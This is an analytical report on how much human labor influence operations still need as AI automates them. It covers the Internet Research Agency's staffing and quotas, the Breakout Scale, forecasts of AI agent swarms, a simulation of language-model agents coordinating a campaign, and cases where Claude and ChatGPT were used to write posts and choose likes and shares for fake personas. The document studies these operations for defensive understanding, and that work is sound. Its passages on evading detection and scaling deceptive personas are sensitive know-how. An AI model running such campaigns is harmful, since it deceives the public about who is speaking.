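# Where human labor remains the bottleneck in automated influence operations, and for how long

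## How influence operations are staffed and what a labor bottleneck is

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what an audience believes or does, usually one that hides who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, and private firms sell them to clients. Definitions differ slightly. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) includes any effort to influence public debate or decision-making that relies at least partly on covert activity, so a campaign of true statements from a false source counts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts more weight on the intent to deceive in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Neither definition covers an embassy that argues its government's case honestly and under its own name.

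Language models now do much of the writing in influence operations. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* foresaw this shift in 2023. How much it changes these operations depends on what other work their staff did. The fullest record of that work comes from the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company registered in 2013 and funded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Court papers, leaked emails, former employees and a Senate inquiry describe how IRA staff spent their days before they had language models to do the work.

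### The eight stages, as people did them

An influence operation has eight stages: planning, target research, content, accounts, posting and conversation, distribution, measurement and supervision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), the indictment of thirteen Russians and three companies, alleges that people did all eight at the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the indictment consistent with much of what former employees had told reporters.

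The agency's leaders did the planning. By May 2014 its stated goal for the United States was to spread distrust of candidates and of the political system in general. Its general director met Prigozhin regularly in 2015 and 2016. In February 2016 the agency circulated an outline of themes for the election year internally, with instructions to criticize Hillary Clinton and the other candidates, except Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

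To research its targets, the agency sent two employees on a three-week trip through nine American states in June 2014, and another to Atlanta that November. Staff in St Petersburg tracked the size of large American political groups on social media, how often they posted and how much response they drew. Some of the research came from targets, including an activist with a Texas organization who mistook an employee for a fellow American and advised concentrating on "purple states". Staff followed the advice and began using the phrase.

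Content meant text, pictures and video. The leaked rules that Global Voices (2015) translated required each post to have set keywords in the headline and body, an image or a video, and at least 700 characters on the day shift or 1,000 on the night shift. A post that broke any of these rules did not count toward the writer's total. Writers also got daily instructions, which just after the murder of the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov in February 2015 included suggesting that Ukrainian officials might have been involved.

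The accounts stage consists of creating and maintaining inauthentic accounts, which are social media accounts that misrepresent who runs them. Each account has a persona, an invented identity with a name, a history and a manner of speaking. One IRA employee ran "Natalya Drozdova", a persona with a blog, profiles on four social networks and a professed interest in art and psychology. The persona posted mostly harmless chat, with occasional political opinions. The U.S. Department of Justice counted hundreds of accounts for the American work alone, along with servers rented in the United States to hide the staff's location.

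Somebody then had to post and answer replies. The American team worked day and night shifts so that posts appeared at plausible hours in U.S. time zones, and managers handed out lists of American holidays. A former employee said staff had to read tens of thousands of comments to learn how Americans argue online.

Distribution, the sixth stage, means getting content in front of real people. From 2015 the agency bought advertisements to promote its groups, some of which had hundreds of thousands of followers by 2016. Staff wrote to the administrators of large political groups, sent press releases to more than thirty media outlets to promote one New York rally, and paid Americans to do tasks at other rallies. The advertisements for one set of Florida rallies reached over 59,000 Facebook users, and about 8,300 of them clicked.

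A data analysis department tracked likes, comments, reposts and changes in audience size. Reviewers checked whether posts sounded American and sent corrections to the writers. In September 2016, one reviewer told the employee running a Facebook group called Secured Borders to attack Clinton more often. Managers watched the rooms by closed-circuit television and penalized staff who missed their quotas or copied old posts.

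### Headcount, budget and quotas

Sources disagree about how many people the St. Petersburg troll factory employed. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia’s Troll Army Hit America*, which drew on emails that hackers leaked in 2014, put the number at over 600. Global Voices reported more than 400 in 2015. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017), a summary of reporting by the Russian outlet RBC, gave a total of 250 or more. Some of the gap may reflect different dates, and some may arise because the staff were split on paper among a dozen legal entities. The figures for the team targeting the United States are close to each other. The indictment gave more than 80 people in July 2016, and RBC's sources gave as many as 90 at the peak.

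Spending is better documented because the FBI obtained the accounts. *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit about the chief accountant, reports actual spending of about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. Those sums cover all of Project Lakhta, the wider program that included the IRA. Only part of the money went to operations aimed at the United States, and much of the rest went to operations aimed at Russia itself, the European Union and Ukraine.

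Wages were low by Western standards. Meduza reports that the American desk paid 80,000 to 120,000 rubles a month, or $1,400 to $2,100. At those rates, ninety people would cost roughly 7 to 11 million rubles a month, or less than $200,000. That is 10 to 15 percent of the 73 million rubles that Project Lakhta requested in September 2016.

The quotas show what managers wanted for the money. According to the leaked documents, each worker on the English-language project was to:

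- comment on news articles 50 times a day;
- keep six Facebook accounts, each with at least three posts a day, and win 500 subscribers by the end of the first month;
- run ten Twitter accounts and tweet 50 times a day.

Ludmila Savchuk, who worked in another department, described a shift of five political posts, ten nonpolitical ones and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts. Shifts lasted twelve hours, which leaves around four minutes per item with no breaks and suggests that most items received little thought. None of these accounts breaks down staff hours by stage, so the share spent on writing can only be guessed.

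### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the stage that limits the whole operation, so easing it improves results more than easing any other stage would. An operation is labor-limited when it lacks people's hours. One way to check is to imagine giving it a hundred more trained workers for free. Labor was the limit if results would rise roughly in proportion to the added workers. If results would barely change, the operation was short of something else, and the IRA's history includes examples of most of the other possible shortages.

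Money is closely related to labor because it hires people, but it also buys things that people cannot make by working harder. Between January and June 2018, the accountant submitted about $66,000 of spending on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, while the proposed budget for those six months exceeded $10 million. A larger sum would have bought more reach without extra writers. Money did not always solve a shortage of skill, however. The agency tried to hire English teachers for its staff, but BuzzFeed still found most of the comments barely coherent. Language models have since removed that labor constraint.

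Access is the permission or technical ability to be where the audience is. One manager wanted to join the 2014 research trip but could not get a visa. In August and September 2017, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter suspended 118 of the agency's communities and accounts, and hiring new writers would not have brought those followers back.

Readers distrusted pro-Russian comments from the start. In 2014 the agency's own analysts reported that readers of American news sites took such comments "extremely negatively" and assumed the writers were ideologues or paid. Anton Nossik, a Russian internet expert quoted by Global Voices, thought paid posts had little effect on political views because it was so hard to see a living person in them. Doubling the number of such comments would probably have made readers more suspicious.

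Influence operations also depend on attention, which no operator controls. Nimmo describes a 2017 Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes. Hardly anyone outside the campaign took it up, and activity was back to zero within a couple of hours.

Whether labor is the bottleneck therefore depends on the result in question, because the number of posts, the number of real people who see them and the number who change their minds can each have a different limit. Swed and Giemza observe in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns* that productivity in St Petersburg fell on very cold days and on holidays. This is good evidence that hours of work limited the agency's output, but it doesn't show whether Americans were any less influenced when output fell.

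### How much automation can add

Automation can raise output only so far while people still do some of the work. Suppose a batch takes 100 hours of human work across all eight stages, and software takes over a share *s* of those hours. The batch now needs 100 × (1 − *s*) hours of human work, so the same staff can produce at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as before.

| Share of hours automated | Human hours left per batch | Output per worker, at most |
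|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 1.67 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 94% | 6 | 16.7 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

This is the limiting case of Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program can run when one part of it will not speed up. Each additional percentage point of automation increases output by more than the last. Automating the first 40 percent of the hours multiplies output by 1.67, and so does going from 90 to 94 percent. Swed and Giemza write that AI makes campaigns potentially more powerful "by orders of magnitude". If that means output per worker, a tenfold increase requires automating 90 percent of all the hours, and a hundredfold increase requires 99 percent. Automating writing alone could achieve this only if writing took up nearly all the hours.

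The formula also shows why the remaining human stage limits output. Once software does 90 of the 100 hours of work, making the software faster saves no human time. Output then depends on the ten hours people still spend approving posts, maintaining accounts or persuading an editor to run an article. Cutting those ten hours to five doubles output.

A real operation would fall short of the ceiling for two reasons. First, automated work creates new human work. If software replaces 90 hours of a 100-hour batch but someone must spend ten hours checking its output, the batch takes 20 hours, and the gain is fivefold instead of tenfold. Second, people do not move freely between jobs. Suppose a hypothetical operation's writers can produce 100 posts a day and its account managers can place 150. Unlimited automated writing would raise output to only 150 posts a day, unless the writers can learn to manage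 accounts.

All of this concerns output. An operation can publish ten times as many posts without anyone reading them, so investigators also want to measure how far the content spreads.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo explains why view counts are a misleading measure of an influence operation's impact. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen IRA content on Facebook, but that figure left out every other platform. It also didn't show how often each person saw the material or whether fake accounts had inflated the traffic. His alternative, the Breakout Scale, is based on where the content spread rather than on total views. An operation plants its message at an insertion point, which may be one community on one platform. A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry the message somewhere new.

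| Category | How far the content has gone | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Iranian posts on Facebook about Scotland's 2014 independence referendum |
| Two | It crosses between communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without breaking out on any | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
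| Three | It crosses between communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the mainstream press picked it up |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | A *Los Angeles Times* article of January 2017 that embedded tweets from two IRA accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters, who called Syria's White Helmets rescuers fake |
| Six | It sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

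A rating describes an operation at one moment, so it can rise and fall over time. The IRA had little organic breakout in September 2014, was at the top of the scale in late 2016, and by October 2019 was on a single platform with limited spread.

The scale has been popular because anyone can check a rating against public evidence. Its weakness is that it measures spread but not effect. Nimmo acknowledges this, noting that a politician may repeat an operation's message in a debate and see it rejected. His Category Six includes two opposing rallies that the IRA organized in Houston in May 2016, where one side was told to feel free to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt.

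When judging recent operations, this matters most for Category Four, because one article in a small outlet can be enough to qualify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation supporting an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts typically drew single-digit engagement, but OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Four because some regional news sites ran its articles. The same report puts a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, in Category Three because no mainstream outlet picked up the material. Yet the first operation is very unlikely to have reached more people than the second. Anthropic's Category Four includes a Russian operation that aired daily on FM radio in the Central African Republic,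 which is far more media exposure than a few placed articles.

Some operations can succeed without spreading. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, makes this its main criticism of the scale, which it argues suits campaigns that seek virality but fails for those that build relationships or settle into a community. A campaign to frighten one dissident into silence, for example, only needs to reach that person. A low category is therefore fair evidence that an operation did not spread, but weaker evidence that it failed. A high category shows that someone outside the operation passed the message on.

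### Who can see what

Estimates of how many people an operation needs also depend on who observed it. AI companies see the preparation. Anthropic notes that operators use its models to plan campaigns, choose targets and write material, often before anything is public, and that once an operation is live, it has to rely on outside research and reports from other companies. OpenAI matched the Argentine articles to text from its own model but could not establish how they got onto the news sites, which was the step the rating was based on.

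Each AI company also sees only how its own models are used. In October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from this user, who claimed 300 operators in one province, mentioned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor them. OpenAI knows about that work only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with the reports.

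Social media platforms have records of what the accounts posted, including posts since deleted, and of how the accounts behaved. Outsiders rarely get these records. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* used data that Facebook, Twitter and Alphabet had given to the Senate, and the public had never seen the ordinary posts in it. But a platform cannot tell from the records of a hundred accounts whether two people run them or forty.

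Leaks, infiltrators and court cases are by far the best evidence on staffing, and the only source for wages, quotas and shift patterns. But this evidence is scarce, usually old by the time it appears, and written by people with something to prove to a boss or a client. BuzzFeed warned that it could not definitively authenticate its documents, and the man named in them as project leader called them a provocation. Official rules can also make an operation look better run than it is. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes an insider from the agency's first weeks: "Nobody upstairs reads our posts, I just copy texts from Wikipedia." According to the indictment, managers were reading posts closely by 2016.

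Outside researchers work from public posts. They usually start studying an operation when it is already running. They do not know what it was meant to achieve and cannot see private messages. They can trace where its content spread, and the Breakout Scale is designed for researchers in this position.

None of these observers can supply a fair sample. Swed and Giemza note that the most effective campaigns may escape detection, and Anthropic says it chose its published cases for being notable and novel, so they are not typical even of the misuse it catches. The exposed operations still employ people, but they may not show how much labor undetected ones need. An operator who types requests into a company's chatbot is easier for that company to catch. A small team running an open-weight model on its own machines would be visible, if at all, only as accounts on a platform, and nobody could tell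 from those accounts how many people ran them.

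## The view that agents will soon need people only to set goals

An agent is an AI model that uses tools and memory to carry out a task over many steps, without a prompt for each one. Some researchers expect teams of agents to take over nearly all the work of an influence operation, leaving people to decide only what to promote and to whom. "This is not a future threat: It's already technically possible," said Luca Luceri of the University of Southern California (USC) in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026).

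*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; final version published in *Science*, 22 January 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Its 22 researchers start from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and later research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The researchers don't blame all of this on technical shortcomings, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But they think the case shows the limits of human staff, who cost money, post only so often and are slow to revise what isn't working. They expect agents to ease all three limits.

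### What a swarm would take over

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms. Older botnets mostly repeated fixed messages on a schedule a person had set.

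The paper lists five advances that would make swarms possible, and each corresponds to work that people did in St Petersburg.

In a swarm of AI personas, each persona would adjust its own posts to local conditions and occasionally synchronize with a central node, so one person could run thousands of them. Supervision otherwise grows with the number of accounts, but a swarm would replace the managers who issued daily instructions at the Internet Research Agency and much of the editing its reviewers did.

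Agents would map communities by charting who follows whom, identify what each one believes, and write appeals to suit it. This would replace the IRA's research trips and its tracking of American political groups. Schroeder and colleagues also expect agents to win followers this way, which would automate part of distribution as well as research on targets.

Human-level mimicry, including realistic profile pictures, suitable slang and irregular posting, would replace the employee who kept up a persona and the reviewer who checked whether it sounded American. Detection generally depends on finding accounts too similar to be independent, so the authors expect varied accounts to evade older detectors.

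Agents could do the work of the IRA's data analysts by optimizing their own messages. They could run what the paper calls "millions of micro-A/B tests", each comparing the response to two versions of a message, and immediately spread the better one.

Agents can work around the clock. More importantly, they could stay in a community for years and slowly change how its members talk, which would be expensive with salaried staff.

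None of the five covers obtaining accounts, although a swarm of thousands of personas needs thousands of accounts. The list is also largely a forecast of what agents "could" or "may" do. The most direct test of whether agents can coordinate without a manager is a simulation.

### A simulated campaign without a manager

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a small social network modeled on X and filled it with 50 agents. Ten were operators, told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 U.S. election. Half of these users leaned toward the campaign's politics and half leaned against them. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

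Each simulation lasted 50 steps. At every step, an agent saw up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from other accounts chosen at random. It could then post, comment, re-share, follow someone or stay silent. The researchers ran the simulation ten times and compared three conditions. In the first, operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts belonged to their teammates. In the third, they also met every five steps to review results and propose tactics, and a separate agent ranked the proposals and sent back the top five.

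| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular strategy meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Similarity of operators' posts, where 1 is identical | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators re-shared, where 1 is identical | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
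| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average number of posts in the chain an operator's post set off | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

Operators given only a goal already directed 83 percent of their re-shares to one another. Random choice would have produced about 18 percent, since nine of the other 49 agents were operators. The hashtag probably explains some of the difference, because only operators knew it at the start, and an agent looking for posts that used it would mostly have found its teammates' posts. Even so, nobody told the agents whom to amplify, a job that a manager in St Petersburg might have had to do.

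The researchers stress a different result, that revealing the teammates' names worked nearly as well as holding strategy meetings. But the prompts in their appendix also told agents who learned the names that they "must actively coordinate" with those accounts and that coordination was "not optional", so the result isn't evidence that names alone produce coordination. It does show that agents can follow an order to coordinate without being told how, which would still save a human operator a good deal of management.

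A larger simulation, with 100 operators among 500 agents, showed broadly the same pattern. Smaller models often struggled to write campaign material that fitted the context, so the result depends on having a capable enough model. The figures for ordinary users' re-shares and comments may not reflect all ten runs, because Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) had reported exactly the same numbers in a preprint based on three runs.

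The simulation is much weaker evidence of what would happen on a real platform. It had no moderation or suspensions, and the operators were given their accounts and made up a fifth of the population. With only fifty agents and random posts in every feed, they also had an audience from the first step, whereas real operators have to build one. The simulated users were the same language model as the operators, so their re-sharing of a post is weak evidence that a person would re-share it. Using a hashtag also doesn't mean agreeing with it. Orlando and colleagues present the results as comparisons between conditions, not as estimates of real-world impact.

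Later work has automated the manager's role more fully. TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* describes a simulated campaign in which a manager agent revised its guidance as measurements came in, while operator agents chose their own actions. This platform was also artificial, so the same limits apply.

### A firm that let Claude choose what to like

There is also evidence from real platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) described an influence-for-hire operation, in which a private firm ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients. Claude wrote replies in each persona's language, prepared prompts for image generators, and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. Anthropic considered the last use the most novel, because earlier operators had mostly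 used language models for writing.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Anthropic identified at least four campaigns. Together, they promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticized European regulation, aimed energy security themes at Europeans and cultural identity themes at Iranians, and supported political figures in Albania and Kenya. Their aims resembled those of governments, but Anthropic did not confirm who the clients were.

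The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but that count includes the operation's own likes and comments on other people's posts, so it doesn't show how many people replied or changed their minds. None of the content went viral. That is weaker evidence of failure because the operation was aiming for long-term engagement instead, but no published figure shows that this slower approach worked.

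Claude replaced the person who reads a post and decides how to react. People still found the clients and took on their political aims, gave each account a political alignment, and built the system that connected Claude's decisions to the accounts. Anthropic called such use semi-autonomous.

Running 100 accounts would take six or seven people at the IRA's quota of sixteen accounts per worker, so automating them saved only about that many workers. The case is good evidence that a model can do this job, but it doesn't show one operator running thousands of personas.

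### What GoLaxy claims and what it has done

Advocates of this view often cite GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University studied 399 pages of its internal documents, apparently leaked by a disgruntled employee. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Benson says the "adaptability of the personas" struck him most. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the two researchers wrote that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational". GoLaxy denied building a bot network or working on elections and called the newspaper's information about it misinformation.

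The company's main product is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, analyzed the documents, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarizes its findings. In theory, GoPro covers most of an operation, from monitoring politics to posting, but the evidence of its use is much stronger for the early stages than for the later ones.

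| Stage | What GoLaxy claims or plans | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Target research | Filtering 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users to find about 3,000 key actors | A weekly report on Taiwan from late 2023 that tracked 634,448 items, and profiles of 170 Taiwanese politicians |
| Content | Text rewritten for each audience, and at least 100 virtual personas able to converse in three languages | Messages recommended in December 2023 for GoLaxy or others to push in Taiwan |
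| Accounts | Hundreds of humanlike accounts on several platforms | Four accounts that Doublethink Lab confidently links to the company |
| Posting | Automatic posts, comments and reposts from one dashboard | Fake Facebook accounts used during the pandemic, with no proof that GoPro ran them |

The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. Former U.S. officials saw no evidence that GoLaxy had run an operation in the United States, although it claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. In the one campaign whose outcome is easy to check, GoLaxy promoted Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy to build support for "Zero Covid", but public opposition forced the government to drop the policy.

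The leak is also poor evidence of what GoLaxy's personas can do now, because most of the documents are undated and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* linked the personas to DeepSeek's reasoning model and reported that GoLaxy had allegedly used them before Taiwan's 2024 election and against critics of Hong Kong's 2020 security law. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, so it can't have powered either campaign, though GoLaxy may well have added it since.

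Despite GoLaxy's sales claims, its staff acknowledged in the documents that building convincing accounts in bulk without detection remained a bottleneck. The firm also employed nearly 1,000 people, though many presumably worked on monitoring public opinion, its openly stated business.

In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion for government clients. She finds that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing, and that most products rely on human operators and use software to manage them. The three main features of one firm's "smart" commenting system are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance, which would be of little use to a company that had replaced its commenters. But Ohlberg also gives a reason to expect more automation abroad. Chinese firms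 have few skilled staff who write foreign languages well, and language models make that shortage matter less.

### The military version

In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yayboke argues that the United States should use agents for influence operations against its rivals. He argues that choosing the audience and the moment matters as much as the message. Agents would find the influential sources on a closed country's internet, keep the list current and collect what those sources publish. Other agents would check and sort the material, detect shifts in mood, and suggest when and where to release a message, which they could also write.

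Yayboke gives people a larger role than Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm to need. In his account, people validate sources, commanders read the agents' summaries, and humans have "multiple points of control" to uphold ethical standards. He would ban the use of these tools domestically or for any content that excuses harm to civilians. He is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in military demand for such tools.

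He wants people involved more for reasons of responsibility than because of what agents can or can't do, so his version of the view is a poor guide to operators who don't share his standards. A firm selling deniable campaigns could drop the ethical review, though it would still want to know that its agents were promoting the right client. A military that keeps the reviews can produce only as much as its reviewers have time to check, however fast its agents are.

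### What has to be true of platforms and audiences

There is fairly good evidence that agents can write, react and coordinate. But the conclusion that an operation needs people only to set its goals also depends on several assumptions about the world outside the operation.

A swarm's accounts have to escape detection to survive. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do this by varying their behavior, but in the USC simulation, better coordination made the operators more alike. When they held strategy meetings, the similarity of their posts reached 0.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary users. Luceri's team suggests that platforms look for this pattern, in which seemingly unconnected accounts share the same content and quickly reinforce one another. The simulation didn't test whether agents can coordinate closely while hiding it, which a successful swarm would have to do.

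Platforms also have to let the fake accounts stay. Platforms plausibly will, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, and Luceri notes that aggressive removal could shrink a platform's count of active users. Schroeder and colleagues argue that if fake accounts drive real people away, the platform loses money and has a reason to act, though they expect it to manage the problem rather than eliminate it. They say the harms they describe are conditional, and more likely where recommendation systems and advertising markets reward coordinated messages.

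Self-optimization can help agents build an audience only if they already have enough viewers to learn from. Suppose 1 percent of viewers share one version of a post and 2 percent share another. By the usual statistical standards, an operator needs about 2,400 views of each version to detect the difference. A million such tests would take nearly five billion views. More efficient test designs need fewer, but agents learn almost nothing from posts that hardly anyone sees, and most exposed campaigns have had little authentic engagement. Even with plenty of views, the agents would be learning what people share, which may differ from what changes their minds.

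Finally, people have to be influenced by a crowd of strangers. Schroeder and colleagues argue that citizens rely more on what their peers seem to believe than on evidence, so many apparently independent voices could shift opinion where one could not. This depends on readers treating unknown accounts as peers. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead become more skeptical, move to smaller groups or rely more on verified outlets.

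The IRA's figures are consistent with both sides of this dispute. If 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content because the IRA had too few staff to reach anyone else, agents could widen the audience. But those users may have seen so much of it because they already followed that kind of politics, in which case agents might mostly send them more.

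## The view that AI does not solve distribution

A swarm of AI agents still needs readers, however well it writes. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and became principal investigator at OpenAI, raised this problem in May 2024, when the company published its first report on influence operations that used its models. OpenAI had banned accounts linked to five such operations in three months. In the NPR story *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (Michigan Public), Nimmo said that anyone can generate content, but that an operation will struggle without credible "distribution systems to land it in front of people."

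An influence operation therefore needs real people to see its content and to find the source believable. A language model makes text cheaper to produce and improves translations, but doesn't by itself provide an audience or a believable source. The five operations produced more content with fewer errors and still failed to reach large audiences. Few real people responded, and some of them did so to call the posts fake. However, none of the five used only AI-generated content, so they are weak evidence of what a fully automated operation could do.

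Models have improved a great deal since then, but OpenAI's view has hardly changed. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI concluded that using AI-generated content did not seem to determine how much engagement an operation got, and that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more. Similarly, romance scammers in Cambodia, also covered in the report, used a chatbot to flirt with Indonesian men but found them through targeted advertisements, which OpenAI considers a key driver of engagement.

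The 2026 conclusion isn't independent support for the 2024 one. OpenAI (2026) still listed Nimmo as principal investigator in June 2026, and a company that sells a text generator has some interest in finding that generated text matters little. But OpenAI published enough detail about one case for readers to check its reasoning.

### Six tweets from one prompt

"Fish Food" is OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following. Their users generated posts for Rybar's own channels and for X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it. In one case, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.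 OpenAI inferred that follower counts were more likely than the use of AI to explain the difference.

ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so AI use can't explain the difference, and the comparison doesn't show whether AI-written tweets do better or worse than human ones. A better test would compare both kinds of tweet from the same account. That may be possible here, because these accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models didn't write.

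Follower counts explain much of the gap between the two tweets but not all of it. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views, or roughly 0.25 views per follower compared with 0.07 for the smaller account. The texts differed, so one may have been more interesting. X may also have recommended the larger account's tweet to people who didn't follow it, or many of the smaller account's followers may have been inactive. Six tweets are too few to separate these explanations, and OpenAI's comparison uses only the two extremes.

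Views also vary enormously between videos on channels with similar follower counts. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes "Stop News", a Russian operation with a TikTok channel on which an AI-generated newsreader presented the news. The channel had about 1,900 followers. Its most viewed video had 63,300 views and its least viewed had 87, a 728-fold difference. Older videos have had longer to collect views, and some views may be fake, but follower count can't explain the gap. OpenAI's June report of the same name (2025) describes a similar spread in "High Five", a Philippine operation with five TikTok channels. Each had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers, and their videos drew from under 100 views to over a million.

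TikTok shows people many videos from accounts they don't follow, so producing more content is more useful than Nimmo's argument suggests. If every video has a small chance of being widely recommended, an operator who makes ten times as many has about ten times as many chances. The Stop News YouTube channel averaged 5,100 views across 50 videos. At that average, 500 videos would get about 2.5 million views, though the average might well fall, because platforms can restrict channels that flood them and the same people may watch repeatedly. OpenAI also saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. Still, "AI doesn't solve distribution" is too strong a claim for platforms that recommend content from unknown accounts, because producing more there can bring more views, though not necessarily more trust.

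### What the exposed operations reached

Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed did worse than Stop News. "Tech and Tariffs" was one of the weakest. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces it to users who were probably in China. They generated short comments and political cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. They told ChatGPT to show President Trump in the cartoons and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

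The comments appeared on X, where the operation's accounts interacted with others that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Several accounts from the two groups had few or no followers, so sharing each other's posts did little to widen the audience. The accounts also quoted a post by an unrelated verified user, which might have helped them reach that user's audience, but OpenAI found no evidence that the operation had spread more widely. Most posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI placed the operation in Category One. This low rating is more believable because OpenAI was a target of the false claims and had a reason to make the threat sound serious.

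The same report describes a campaign that blamed data centers for rising American electricity bills. Its operators, who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, seem to have understood the distribution problem well. A document they uploaded to ChatGPT discussed building a Facebook audience through groups, recommendations and paid advertisements, but OpenAI found no meaningful breakout by the campaign.

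Anthropic gave its lowest rating to an operation in Kenya, where one person used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others said the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator chose the topics, arguments and hashtags, and told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The operator used the same method to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

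Anthropic placed the Kenyan operation in Category One because its activity stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. It also said the operation failed to reach or influence any real people. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since local influencers presumably have some real followers and people can read a tweet without responding. The lack of visible engagement does show that the operation failed to start a public conversation.

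OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign, exposed in August 2026, in which operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose "sovereignty index" favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles, which ChatGPT had not written, and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation could therefore get respectable writing easily, but it lacked readers. Its typical social media posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* also calls the reach modest and notes that the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

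OpenAI and Anthropic gave Breakout ratings to at least 22 operations they exposed in 2025 and 2026. A dash means no usable figure is available.

| Operation | Exposed by | Volume produced | Accounts or outlets | Best engagement or audience observed | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | OpenAI, June 2026 | Large batches of comments | — | Little or none on most posts | One |
| Kenyan political tweets | Anthropic, September 2026 | Batches of 50 | — | None found outside the network | One |
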